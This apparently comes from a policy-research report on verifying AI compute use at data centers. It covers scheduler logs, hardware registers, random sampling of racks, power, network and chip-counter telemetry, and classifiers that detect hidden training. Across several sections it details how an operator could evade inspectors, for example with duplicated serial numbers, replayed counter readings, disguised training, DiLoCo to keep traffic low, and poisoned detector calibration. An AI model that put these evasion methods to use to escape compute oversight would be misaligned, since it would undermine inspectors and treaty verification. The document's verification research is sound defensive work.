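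A genuine outage can last for weeks. ARCHER2's *SP Report 3Q25* (2025) describes how the British national supercomputer was off from August 29 to September 17, 2025, while contractors replaced dangerous electrical equipment. The outage lasted 461 hours, or 21 percent of the quarter. The report also gives utilization for the quarter as 90 percent, which must exclude the outage because the machine was on for only 79 percent of the quarter. An inspector who multiplied that figure by all the hours in the quarter would greatly overestimate the logged work.

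Similarly, Polaris has 560 nodes, but ALCF bases its utilization on 504 "reportable" ones. The other 56, with 224 GPUs, are for on-demand work such as analyzing data while an experiment is running. In 2024 Polaris delivered 4,196,561 node-hours, about 95 percent of what 504 nodes could supply in a year but only 85 percent of what 560 could. ALCF also caps each day's utilization at 100 percent, presumably because work on the extra nodes can raise it above that. ALCF discloses all of this, and inspectors should expect a Prover to do the same.

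Both facilities also exclude jobs that ran during outages. Some accelerators can therefore be active during an outage, so inspectors should ask for the excluded jobs separately.

Nodes spend much more time unused than down for outages, and unused time also varies more. Scheduling policy may explain some of the unused time, since nodes must sit idle while Slurm or a similar scheduler gathers enough of them for a very large job. On Frontier, jobs using at least a fifth of the machine took 58 percent of the node-hours. But similarly large jobs took 55 percent on Polaris, which had far less unused time, so policy can't fully explain it.

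Utilization can be much lower on shared research systems. *The National Research Platform* (2025) reports that average GPU utilization on a Kubernetes cluster with more than 1,400 GPUs rose from 21 to 31 percent after administrators introduced reservations for one popular model. These figures may not be comparable with the share of node-hours in which jobs ran, but they make it harder to call any particular amount of idle time suspicious.

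Idle time is large enough to conceal a serious violation. A data center with 10,000 accelerators has 14.4 million accelerator-hours in 60 days. If 26.7 percent went unused, as on Summit, that would be 3.8 million accelerator-hours, well above the 2.88 million at the low end of "large-scale". An inspector therefore couldn't tell from a normal idle share whether the accelerators were actually idle.

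### Figures from AI clusters

Clusters built for AI better show how operators handle spares and repairs. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a Korean cluster with 504 GPUs that trained a large language model in late 2025. Three of its 63 nodes, or about 5 percent, were spares. Operators also kept nodes out of large training jobs because of confirmed faults, slow performance or caution. Three nodes accounted for more than half of these exclusions over 73 days.

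Some of those nodes were slow but had not clearly failed. Such a node may produce no error code, and the operators noticed the problem only by comparing the speed of different training sessions. An honest operator may therefore have taken a node out of use with no hardware fault on record. Inspectors can still ask for the speed comparisons and for the result of a test done before the node returned to service.

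Repair times range from minutes to weeks:

- *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) estimates an average of 0.3 hours to return a failed node to service, typically by draining it, rebooting it and running a health check.
- *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of roughly 1,700 to 2,100 accelerators where the average fell from 55.5 hours to about 5 after staff automated the process.
- Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta (2026), in *SAKURAONE*, count 21 faults in three months on a Japanese cluster with 800 GPUs. Restarting the node fixed ten of them, while three required replacement parts that took days to weeks to arrive.

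A node that has been down for two weeks is not suspicious in itself, but the operator should have correspondence with a supplier that explains the delay. The operator may not be able to give exact times. Konishi and colleagues decided against publishing formal repair statistics because their incident records came from staff messages with imprecise timestamps. Of the 21 faults they saw, 13 occurred in the first month of full operation, so an operator can honestly report more downtime for a new cluster than for an established one.

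Allocated time also needs a benchmark. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (Lei, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of 756 GPUs at a university that uses Slurm. In jobs lasting at least two hours, the GPUs were active 61 percent of the time. They had no program loaded for 24 percent of the time, and for the remaining 15 percent a program was loaded but did almost nothing.

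Large training jobs waste much less GPU capacity than small jobs. On the Japanese cluster, median GPU utilization was 98.4 percent for jobs on 17 to 32 nodes and 23.4 percent for jobs on a single node. *SIGMA* found that accelerators were active for more than 99 percent of the time allocated to jobs. Inspectors should therefore expect high activity where a Prover declares large training runs and much lower activity where it declares debugging or data preparation, a difference that Slurm's Allocated column doesn't show.

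### What it means when the columns balance

If the figures in a report don't add up, it may contain a double count, a copying error or an alteration, and the operator should be able to explain which. A correct sum shows only that the figures are consistent with each other, which is weak evidence because SchedMD defines Idle as the time left over after the other four categories.

Nodes that were never added to Slurm, like the 50 extra ones in the hypothetical data center, are missing from both sides of the sum, so a balanced report doesn't show whether such nodes exist.

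## Counting nodes and accelerators independently of the scheduler

Slurm's totals include only the nodes someone has added to Slurm, so inspectors have to count a site's accelerators themselves. Their count is the first term of the accounting identity. Because hardware comes and goes during the month, inspectors need a register rather than a single number. It should list each accelerator's serial number, its node, the node's position in the racks, and the dates the accelerator arrived and left.

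### Purchase and shipping records

Records of an accelerator begin before it reaches the data center, and other companies hold some of them. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, list the documents an auditor could compare: purchase orders, invoices, carriers' tracking data, bills of lading and warehouse receiving reports. Their subject is American export controls, where the concern is that chips have left an approved site. An inspector checking a job log can use the same documents, but is also concerned about chips that arrived without being declared.

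Sellers' records are more useful than the Prover's own purchase records because the Prover didn't write them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes collecting several years of sales records from chip makers, distributors and server makers, with international inspectors checking samples. It argues that even secret government programs probably bought their chips through traceable channels. The argument is weaker where the government also controls the chip maker.

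Avellar and Grunewald rate document checks as low in effectiveness. Companies can forge documents or hide behind shell companies, and many chips pass through small resellers around the world. Export filings also show everything ever shipped to a buyer, which may differ from what the buyer has now. Inspectors can still use documents to estimate how much hardware they should find. If suppliers' invoices show 1,250 nodes delivered to a site and Slurm lists 1,200, inspectors know before they arrive that they should look for another 50.

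### Serial numbers and the walk through the racks

Inside the data center, inspectors should work from their own map of the floor. They start at one wall and record every rack position, including empty ones, then do the same in storerooms, repair areas and loading docks. At three minutes per node, a pair of inspectors would need about 63 hours for 1,250 nodes. The operator should either move nothing during the count or log each move as it happens. Otherwise, staff could hide a node by carrying it from an uncounted row to one already counted.

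A serial-number sticker is weak evidence of what is inside a server. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, non-working replica servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers stood in for machines that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the credentials of the people who meet them, test that equipment works and examine labels for tampering.

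The alleged smugglers needed an overcount. A Prover that had moved accelerators to a secret site would also need an overcount, but one with undeclared nodes in a known hall would need an undercount. Inspectors therefore have to guard against both errors.

Reading a serial number electronically is better than reading it from a sticker, and attestation, in which a chip proves its identity with a built-in cryptographic key, is better still. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers to screen devices and attestation to confirm them. Attestation only works on a chip that is powered on and working, so it can't confirm boxed spares or broken parts. A rival government may not accept it at all. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes that each side treat any chip made outside its own control as untrusted, even after inspecting it.

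The register should list accelerators as well as nodes, because technicians swap parts. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's process for repairing machines that each have more than 100 replaceable units. A node can keep its serial number for years while the accelerators inside it change, and a register of nodes alone wouldn't show where the removed ones went.

### Switch ports and power feeds

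Large training runs need fast connections between nodes, so almost any node that could join one has cables running to a network switch. If each node in the hypothetical data center uses eight switch ports, 1,200 nodes need 9,600 ports and 1,250 need 10,000. Inspectors who find 400 more cables than the declared nodes require can follow them to the other end. Switches also keep tables of connected devices, but the Prover runs the switches, so the cables are better evidence. This check can miss nodes that serve a model on their own, since they may need only an ordinary network connection. It can also miss a separate cluster with its own switches in another room.

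Another way to look for undeclared chips, which Scher and Thiergart suggest, is to compare a data center's actual power draw with the draw expected from the type and number of its declared chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that facilities already meter their power and considers the method ready for coarse detection.

Total power draw is a coarse measure for detecting a few dozen nodes. If each node draws 10 kilowatts at full load, the 50 unlisted nodes would add 0.5 megawatts to the 12 megawatts drawn by the other 1,200. Changes in cooling or in the jobs themselves could easily hide a difference of 4 percent, and nodes that are switched off add nothing. The wiring is more informative than the total because it shows where power can go. Inspectors can trace each circuit from the distribution panel to its rack and ask about any that lead somewhere else.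 They can also use the capacity of a feed to limit the possible count, since a room with a one-megawatt supply can't run more than 100 such nodes at full load, however many it holds.

### Building plans and undeclared rooms

Even an accurate count of racks is of little use if it leaves out a hall. Nuclear inspectors address this problem through design information verification. The operator fills in a questionnaire about the facility's purpose, capacity and layout, and about where nuclear material is kept and how it moves. The operator must update the answers when something changes. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then check that the operator has built and is running the facility as described.

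For a data center, the declaration would cover every room, with its floor area, power supply, cooling and network connections. Inspectors could compare the building's outside dimensions with those of the rooms inside, then follow power lines, cooling pipes and fiber cables to check that each one ends somewhere on the plan. If a chilled-water pipe disappears behind a wall, inspectors would have good reason to ask for access to the space behind it.

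Advance notice matters less when inspectors verify a building's design than when they count servers, because a room is harder to remove than a rack, which staff can move in an afternoon. In August 2025, the IAEA gave Iran advance notice of inspections and design verifications at three nuclear facilities (IAEA, 2025). On hardware inspections, Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that an American bill on chip smuggling would allow "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random or at short notice, so operators could move incriminating equipment before auditors arrived.

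### Keeping the count valid between visits

The count starts to go out of date when the inspectors leave. To keep it valid, they need records of every accelerator that enters or leaves, and a way to detect unrecorded movements. They can then use the records to predict the next count, as in this invented example for November.

| Entry | Accelerators |
|---|---|
| Inspectors' count, November 1 | 10,000 |
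| New deliveries | +400 |
| Returned from repair | +12 |
| Sent for repair | −15 |
| Scrapped | −5 |
| Transferred to another site | −64 |
| **Expected count, November 30** | **10,328** |

If inspectors find 10,392 accelerators on November 30, the excess is 64, which is the number in the transfer. The eight nodes may never have left, and inspectors can look for them by serial number at both sites. Inspectors should compare serial numbers even if the totals agree, because one unrecorded arrival and one unrecorded departure would cancel out.

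Dates matter because capacity is counted in accelerator-hours. If the 400 new accelerators arrived halfway through the 30-day month, they add 144,000 accelerator-hours to the total. Counting them for the whole month would add 288,000 and create a false remainder of 144,000 accelerator-hours.

Published failure rates give inspectors an idea of how much hardware honest operators move, though the figures measure different things:

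- *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs, with 78 percent of interruptions due to hardware. At that rate, a site with 1,250 nodes would have about 67 hardware interruptions in a 30-day month.
- *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month, with many failures requiring repair by the vendor.
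- Avellar and Grunewald cite a physical replacement rate of about 0.45 percent a year among 1,056 GPUs at an American supercomputing center. For 10,000 accelerators, that would be 45 replacements a year.

Most interruptions evidently don't require replacing an accelerator. Wen and colleagues note that technicians can fix many faults by removing a component and plugging it back in. So for an operator with 10,000 accelerators, reporting 70 hardware faults in a month is unremarkable, but shipping out 300 accelerators as faulty in a year is well above the supercomputing center's rate. That center is only one site, and IBM's figures suggest that others may send away more hardware. Inspectors should compare the operator's repair records with the vendor's, which should list the same serial numbers.

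Spare accelerators outnumber those under repair. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, used failure data from a university cluster to simulate larger systems and estimated that they would need 5 to 20 percent extra capacity. For a site that needs 10,000 accelerators, 20 percent is 2,000, enough to reach the low end of "large-scale" in 60 days. An operator could justify that many spares on engineering grounds, so inspectors should record where each one is.

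Inspectors can seal an empty hall or hardware that is supposed to stay in place, such as boxed spares or a rack of retired machines, and a broken seal then needs an explanation. Seals would be a nuisance on working racks, where 67 hardware interruptions a month might lead technicians to break two or more on an ordinary day, and inspectors would soon learn nothing from the broken seals.

For working areas, cameras on the doors and loading docks are more practical, because accelerators can enter or leave only through a few places. Avellar and Grunewald recommend cameras that sign their footage with a key stored in the hardware, each in view of another camera that would record any tampering. Access logs can record who went in. Aarne (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, proposes combining such cameras and logs with attestation from the chips so that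 outsiders could check a whole data center. These components exist, but Aarne says agreements can't rely on them without precise standards.

A determined state might defeat any one of these devices. Cankaya does not expect any seal to offer full assurance against such an adversary in the near future, and wants continuous monitoring of who enters and which machines they touch. Ansari argues for a more modest standard, like the IAEA's, under which tampering leaves evidence even if nobody can prevent it.

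Inspectors also have to decide how often to recount. The IAEA's timeliness goals determine how often and how intensively it must check, and according to its 2025 report, verification of Iran's declared stock of highly enriched uranium was overdue. An AI agreement could base a similar schedule on how quickly hidden accelerators could reach its threshold. 4,000 of them could reach the large-scale threshold in 30 days, so a yearly count without monitoring in between would come far too late.

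### How many rack positions to inspect

Full counts are slow, so inspectors can check a random sample of rack positions on most visits. Suppose a fraction *p* of the positions hold nodes that are missing from the operator's list. One randomly chosen position misses all of those nodes with probability 1 − *p*. If inspectors choose *n* positions independently, every choice misses with probability (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of finding at least one unlisted node is therefore:

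**detection probability = 1 − (1 − p)^n**

A single detected instance of cheating is enough to start an investigation. Cankaya points out that a Prover that wants to keep its cheating secret fails if random sampling catches it once.

The formula allows inspectors to pick the same position twice, which they wouldn't do in practice. When they don't, each miss slightly raises the chance that the next position holds an unlisted node. With *N* positions, of which *D* hold unlisted nodes, the first choice misses with probability (*N* − *D*)/*N*, the second with probability (*N* − *D* − 1)/(*N* − 1), and so on. Multiplying the *n* terms together gives:

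**detection probability = 1 − [(N − D)/N × (N − D − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − D − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)]**

If a data center has 2,040 nodes and the operator has listed 2,000 of them, the unlisted fraction *p* is 40/2,040, or about 2 percent. For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 40 unlisted nodes, inspectors need to check 152 positions by the first formula and 146 by the second, so about 150 is enough.

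If inspectors chose their sample from the operator's list, they would have no chance of finding an unlisted node, even if they inspected all 2,000 nodes on it.

The sample size depends heavily on how much hidden hardware the Verifier is willing to miss. The table applies the second formula to an assumed 2,000 listed nodes with eight accelerators each.

| Unlisted nodes | Accelerator-hours they could supply in 60 days | Positions to inspect for 95% detection |
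|---|---|---|
| 10 | 115,200 | 520 |
| 40 | 460,800 | 146 |
| 250 | 2,880,000 | 26 |

A Verifier concerned only with a single site reaching the large-scale threshold could inspect 26 positions, but it would need a stricter standard if a Prover could spread a violation over several sites.

These results assume that inspectors choose individual nodes at random. Opening whole racks is quicker than visiting scattered positions, but it can be much less likely to find unlisted nodes. If the 2,040 nodes sit eight to a rack and the 40 unlisted ones fill five racks, inspectors who open 19 random racks check 152 nodes but have only a 32 percent chance of opening at least one of the five. Empty positions also increase the sample needed. If the halls have 2,400 positions and 360 are empty, inspectors must check 172 positions instead of 146.

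Inspectors must also be able to recognize an unlisted node. Suppose the operator has given each of the 40 unlisted nodes a copy of a listed node's serial number. An inspector who checked only whether the number was on the list would pass all 40. Comparing serial numbers within the sample would reveal a duplicate only if the sample included both nodes with that number, and the chance of that for at least one of the 40 pairs is about 18 percent. The operator's list should therefore include each node's rack position, so that inspectors can see when a copied number is in the wrong place.

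### Registries, location checks and fleet software in 2026

A chip registry would give inspectors a list that doesn't come from the data center. Avellar and Grunewald propose that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American agency that enforces export controls, keep a registry of the serial number and owner of every controlled chip. The agency already requires some approved foreign data centers to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. With a full registry, inspectors could compare the chips registered to a site with the chips in its racks, and any chip missing from the registry would need an explanation.

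The registry could also support their proposal for random return requests. The agency would pick a serial number and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to a nearby American embassy or similar office.

Location verification works remotely. A trusted server sends a signal to a chip, the chip answers with its cryptographic key, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Avellar and Grunewald report a working prototype for NVIDIA's H100 chips and estimate that a server network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The chip must be installed and connected, so the method can't track one in a warehouse, and an operator may be able to manipulate the delay. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, favors signals of this kind, with physical inspections to follow up leads, but concludes that the method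 has serious shortcomings that have received too little attention.

Return requests and location checks start from chips that are already registered, so they can show that a registered chip is missing but can't reveal an unregistered one.

American law may soon require something similar for exported chips. The Chip Security Act would require the government to choose a way to verify their location, such as inspections, company statements or location signals. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays a report that NVIDIA, a member of the association, had privately told one of the bill's sponsors that it could implement them. In early December, lawmakers were still trying to attach a group of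 chip bills to the annual defense bill, and Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had announced his support.

Vendors' software is further along. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's free Fleet Intelligence service became generally available in May. A small program on each node sends NVIDIA data about the node's GPUs, whichever scheduler the site uses. The service keeps an inventory and can check GPUs by attestation every day, but attestation covers only the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, not the older Hopper chips.

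Such an inventory could expose a node that Slurm doesn't list. But NVIDIA describes Fleet Intelligence as optional, and it covers only nodes where the operator has installed the program. A Prover that left 50 nodes out of Slurm could leave them out of Fleet Intelligence too.

### Sites that nobody has declared

All this work establishes how many accelerators are at the sites that inspectors visit. Baker and colleagues look to other methods, such as national intelligence and whistleblowers, to find hidden data centers. Avellar and Grunewald recall that the IAEA's early reliance on inspecting facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency later drew on a much wider range of information about each country.

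Counts at known sites can still help the search. Suppose sellers' records show that a country bought 500,000 accelerators, and inspectors count 470,000 at its declared sites. The country would have to account for the other 30,000 with records of scrapping, resale or export. This comparison misses smuggled chips, because the sellers' records show them going to a different country. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 chips into China through 2025. The middle estimate is 660,000, about a third of the country's computing power.

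## Measuring which accelerators were active

Inspectors know from a hardware count how many accelerators a site could have used. To find unlogged work, they also need to know which accelerators were active and when, including those on nodes that Slurm lists as idle, down or under maintenance. The table lists instruments that can help, ordered from the chip outward.

| Instrument | What it measures | How often | Who usually controls it |
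|---|---|---|---|
| Counters on the chip | Power, energy, utilization, memory use, temperature | Up to about ten new power readings a second | The operator, through its software |
| Server management controller | Power, temperatures and fan speeds of one server | Usually every few seconds or minutes | The operator |
| Meter on a rack power unit | Electricity drawn by a rack or by one outlet | Depends on the meter, often every second or minute | The operator, or inspectors if they install their own |
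| Network port counters | Bytes and packets passing through a port | A running count that software reads every few seconds | The operator |
| Building meters | Electricity entering the site, heat leaving it | From many times a second to every 15 minutes | The utility, the operator or inspectors |

### Active hours and operations

An accelerator-hour is active if the accelerator was working, however efficiently. The number of operations it performed in that hour is much harder to establish. Baker and colleagues put utilization anywhere from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the workload, the hardware and the code. Two accelerators that were each busy for an hour could therefore differ ninetyfold in how much computing they did. The industry also bills customers by the accelerator-hour, so operators are used to counting them.

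Power readings distinguish working chips from idle ones fairly well. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard et al., 2026) reports that NVIDIA's H100 drew 72.5 watts when idle and about 695 watts under a heavy benchmark, so a reading that was off by 20 percent would still show which of these two states the chip was in.

The power draw of busy chips varies much more than that benchmark suggests. Zand, Nguyen and Runesha tested the newer B200 and B300 in *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (2026). The B300, rated at 1,100 watts, drew 95 percent of that with one image-recognition model and only 36 percent, or 396 watts, with another. The second model consisted of many small operations, and the chip seems to have spent much of its time waiting between them. An inspector who expected every busy B300 to draw about 1,000 watts would wrongly count a chip running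 the second model as mostly unused.

It is safer to set the line between idle and active chips a little above the idle level, though that level varies. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports readings between 62.9 and 96.2 watts on an idle A100, an older NVIDIA chip, with the highest immediately after heavy work. A line at 150 watts would leave some margin above the idle readings for both the A100 and the H100. An operator could slow its chips to stay below the line, but each chip would then do less work. Inspectors can't simply convert power into operations, because in the paper's worst case, the amount of hidden computing that the power readings couldn't rule out exceeded the chip's entire capacity for the declared kind of arithmetic.

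### Counters on the chip

NVIDIA's chips report their power, temperature, clock speeds, memory use and utilization to software on the node. Utilization is the share of recent time in which the chip was running at least one routine, so a small routine that occupies a fraction of the chip can produce a reading of 100 percent. The counter is therefore a good guide to how many hours a chip was active, but a poor one to how many operations it performed.

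The power readings have gaps. According to *PowerSensor3* (2025), NVIDIA's chips update their readings about ten times a second, and until a software update in 2023 the readings were averages. Yang and Adámek (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested more than 70 GPUs and found that the sensors in the A100 and H100 sample power during only 25 percent of the running time. Inspectors looking for jobs that last hours can mostly ignore these gaps, because ordinary work is unlikely to fall only within them. The gaps matter more for detecting short bursts of work and estimating energy use.

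Some chips also keep a running total of the energy they have used, which inspectors can use to check the time between visits. Suppose Slurm lists a node as idle for a whole 30-day month. At 72.5 watts, each H100 in it should have used about 52 kilowatt-hours. If one chip's total rose by 200 kilowatt-hours, the chip must have worked for at least 237 hours, and longer if it ran below full power. Reloading the driver resets the total to zero, so inspectors should check the date of the last reload before they accept a low figure.

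All these readings reach inspectors through the operator's software. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, point out that an operator could report values it never measured, or replay readings from a permitted job while a hidden one ran. Ansari considers existing counters weak evidence against an adversary because they were designed for debugging.

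If the counter readings are accurate, they can help distinguish training from other work. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read nine counters once a second on nine types of NVIDIA GPU. Their data came from about 117 GPU-hours of training, inference (running a finished model), other computing and idling. A classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy, and it misclassified 3.06 percent of the non-training samples as training.

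To account for dishonest users, Rahman and Tajdari spent five rounds disguising training in new ways and then retraining the classifier to catch it. When a disguise was new to the classifier and exploited knowledge of its inner workings, the classifier caught between 43 and 87 percent of the training. However, they assumed that nobody could forge the counters. Guaranteeing this against an operator would require a protected way to read the counters on the chips, signed transmissions, and monitoring software that outsiders could verify. The results are therefore more useful to a cloud company monitoring its customers than to inspectors monitoring the cloud company.

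In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) try to detect GPU use without trusting either the node or the chip. They have the GPU run test computations and look for signs of its utilization in the results. One test, for example, times access to data to establish whether the data is in the GPU's own memory. These tests may help where inspectors can't install sensors, but they still run on the operator's hardware.

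### The server's management controller

Most data center servers contain a small separate computer, called a baseboard management controller, that staff use to monitor and restart the machine remotely. It runs its own software, even when the main operating system is off. If an administrator drained a node, started a different operating system on it and ran a program by hand, Slurm would not record the program, but the controller would still measure the extra power and heat. Many sites store these readings, so inspectors can ask for those from past months.

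The controller measures the power draw of the whole server, including its processors, memory and fans. Eight H100s at 695 watts each draw about 5.6 kilowatts, while *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) reports averages as high as 7.79 kilowatts for an eight-GPU server in training. Inspectors who divide a rack's power draw by the manufacturer's rated maximum of 10.2 kilowatts per server can undercount active servers. They would count three servers in a rack drawing 31 kilowatts, but it could be running four in training at 7.79 kilowatts each.

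Work on the ordinary processors also raises the power reading, so a moderate increase doesn't prove that the accelerators were active. The operator could also falsify the readings, because it controls the controller's software and any archive of its readings. But false readings would have to agree with every other instrument to go undetected. If the controllers in a rack report a total of 10 kilowatts and the inspectors' own meter shows 31, the operator would have to explain the difference.

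### Meters on rack power units

Baker and colleagues suggest counting active chip-hours with electricity meters on each rack's power distribution unit, the set of outlets that supplies the rack's servers. Inspectors can own the meters and install them without changing the servers.

In a data center with a normal load of 20 megawatts, 40 extra servers drawing 10 kilowatts each would add 0.4 megawatts, or 2 percent. This increase may be hard to distinguish from normal variation on a building meter. With four servers to a rack, the extra servers would fill ten racks, and the meter on each would show 40 kilowatts where the records list an empty or idle rack. Inspectors would see this at once and know which racks to open.

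Inspectors need to allow for the power an idle rack draws. In a rack with 32 H100s, the chips alone draw about 2.3 kilowatts when idle and 22 kilowatts at full load. With a gap this wide, one reading a minute would be enough to count active hours.

If inspectors take only occasional readings, the operator could reduce its work just before each one. Baker and colleagues recommend either random readings or regular ones so frequent that slowing down for them would be impractical. A meter that adds up energy continuously makes this evasion harder, because its total includes the energy used between readings.

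Power meters miss electricity that servers draw from unmetered sources. Many servers are connected to two separate power feeds so that they keep running if one fails. An inspector who meters only one feed could miss half the load or more. Baker and colleagues also warn of hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators. Inspectors who traced the circuits during the hardware count may already have found such cables. They can also watch a planned shutdown of the rack's declared circuits. Any server that keeps running must have another power source.

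A hidden generator would have to supply 288,000 kilowatt-hours to run the 40 servers for 30 days. At a typical 3.5 to 4 kilowatt-hours per liter, it would burn more than 70,000 liters of diesel, which is hard to deliver unnoticed. A gas generator with its own pipeline needs no deliveries, so inspectors should meter the gas as well.

Baker and colleagues propose packaging the meters so that tampering is visible, with cameras as a second check. To protect the owner, they borrow two practices from nuclear inspections. Inspectors read the meters on site under the owner's supervision, so that no data leaves by remote transmission, and the owner may examine a random sample of meters for unauthorized functions.

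### One sensor per chip or one per rack

A rack meter can't always show how many accelerators were active, because different numbers of active chips can draw the same total power. For example, a rack of 32 B300s draws about 12.7 kilowatts if all of them run the image model that draws 396 watts per chip. It draws about the same if only ten run the model that draws 1,045 watts per chip and the other 22 sit idle at, say, 100 watts each.

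Inspectors can deal with this by counting every accelerator in a rack as active whenever the rack's power is clearly above its idle level. This gives a safe upper limit, but it could leave an honest operator with 22 accelerator-hours to explain for every hour the ten chips work. Metering each server separately reduces the overcount to at most seven chips per eight-chip server. A site with 10,000 accelerators would need 1,250 of these meters.

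Putting a sensor on every chip removes the ambiguity but costs much more. That site would need 10,000 sensors, and some might have to go inside the servers. The experiments so far have used a card with a separate power cable that a researcher can clamp a probe around. Many accelerators built for large training runs plug directly into a shared board instead. Baker and colleagues expect that measuring individual chips precisely may require changing the server's design.

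Gargiulo and Kulp tested such a probe on one NVIDIA H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads, including an idle chip. A classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models it had not seen. They also disguised training in four ways, assuming an adversarial operator who controls everything on the GPU but cannot touch the probe. The classifier caught at least 99 percent of training under three of the disguises, even when it had no examples of the disguise being used. The fourth disguise mixes small updates to a model into ordinary inference. The classifier caught it 48 to 88 percent of the time, or at least 98 percent with an extra rule for spotting the updates. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

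A completeness check has to cover more than training, since an unlogged chatbot also uses accelerators. The method in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) suits this purpose better because it tests for any departure from the declared work. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of supply current on an H200 and fitted a detector only to recordings of declared inference and idling. The detector flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second samples that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. It was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time during undeclared non-AI work.

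On a separate test day, the detector found all 188 episodes of training hidden within inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, most of which was idle time. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but at one per 8.8 hours, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors would have to disregard isolated alarms and look for long-lasting alarms on many chips, which a large-scale violation would produce.

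The operator's best chance to cheat is while inspectors are recording the declared work. When Kimpson added 18 samples of training to the 340 samples used to set the alarm level, the detector missed all of one hidden training run without raising more false alarms. Inspectors therefore have to supervise the recordings and later test the detector on known training that resembles the declared work. The experiment used one chip and a small model, and Kimpson did not adapt the disguises to the detector, so a determined operator might hide training better.

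High-frequency sensors can also reveal too much. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research that used physical signals from GPUs to recover the design of neural networks and even their weights (the numbers a model learns in training). An operator has good reason to refuse a sensor that might expose this information. A meter that records a rack's power once a minute should be easier to accept.

### Network port counters

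Every port on a network switch counts the bytes and packets that pass through it, so inspectors can use these counts to look for the heavy traffic of a large training run.

In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) compared training with inference on two nodes, each with two A100s. Training sent about 1 gigabyte a second between the nodes on average, while inference sent about 10 kilobytes a second. Their software recorded the traffic counters every 15 seconds, which is too slow to show individual bursts but fast enough for a five-minute average.

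Low network traffic doesn't show that a node was idle. In tests on two nodes, inference kept the accelerators busy while sending very little between them, so a hall of servers running a chatbot could look almost inactive by this measure. High traffic doesn't prove that accelerators were active either, because copying files or loading a model onto a node also produces it. Traffic counters are most useful alongside power readings. If 64 nodes that Slurm lists as idle are drawing heavy power and exchanging terabytes an hour, they are probably working on one job.

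Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tried to evade their own check with DiLoCo, a training method in which nodes work separately and combine their results only occasionally. DiLoCo cut the data sent between nodes from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. An operator using such a method could keep traffic low for most of the run, but power use would remain high.

In the proposed procedure, the Verifier supplies the monitoring software, but the Prover installs it and has to attest that it covers every link between nodes and that nobody has altered the readings. Inspectors who have traced the network cables during the hardware count can check the coverage themselves, but they would need hardware they trust to check that the readings are unaltered. Port counters also measure only the amount of traffic, whereas network taps can capture its content.

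### The building's power and cooling

A building needs only a few meters, and they can cover machines that inspectors don't know about. But a rise of 2 percent, like the one from the 40 extra servers, is hard to detect. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's observation that the speed of its Llama 3 training varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day.

A larger violation is easier to see. The 2,000 accelerators at the low end of "large-scale" would fill 250 servers, which would draw 2.5 megawatts at 10 kilowatts each. That is 12.5 percent of a 20-megawatt load, but only 1.25 percent of the load at a 200-megawatt site.

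If inspectors have rack meters as well as a building meter, they can subtract the rack readings from the building total to find how much power is used elsewhere. Vercellino and colleagues note that computing equipment can account for as much as 90 percent of a site's power. If the racks normally use 18 of a site's 20 megawatts, the other 2 megawatts go to cooling, lighting and losses. Forty servers on unmetered circuits would raise that 2 megawatts to 2.4, an increase of 20 percent. Cooling changes with the weather, so inspectors would have to compare days with similar weather.

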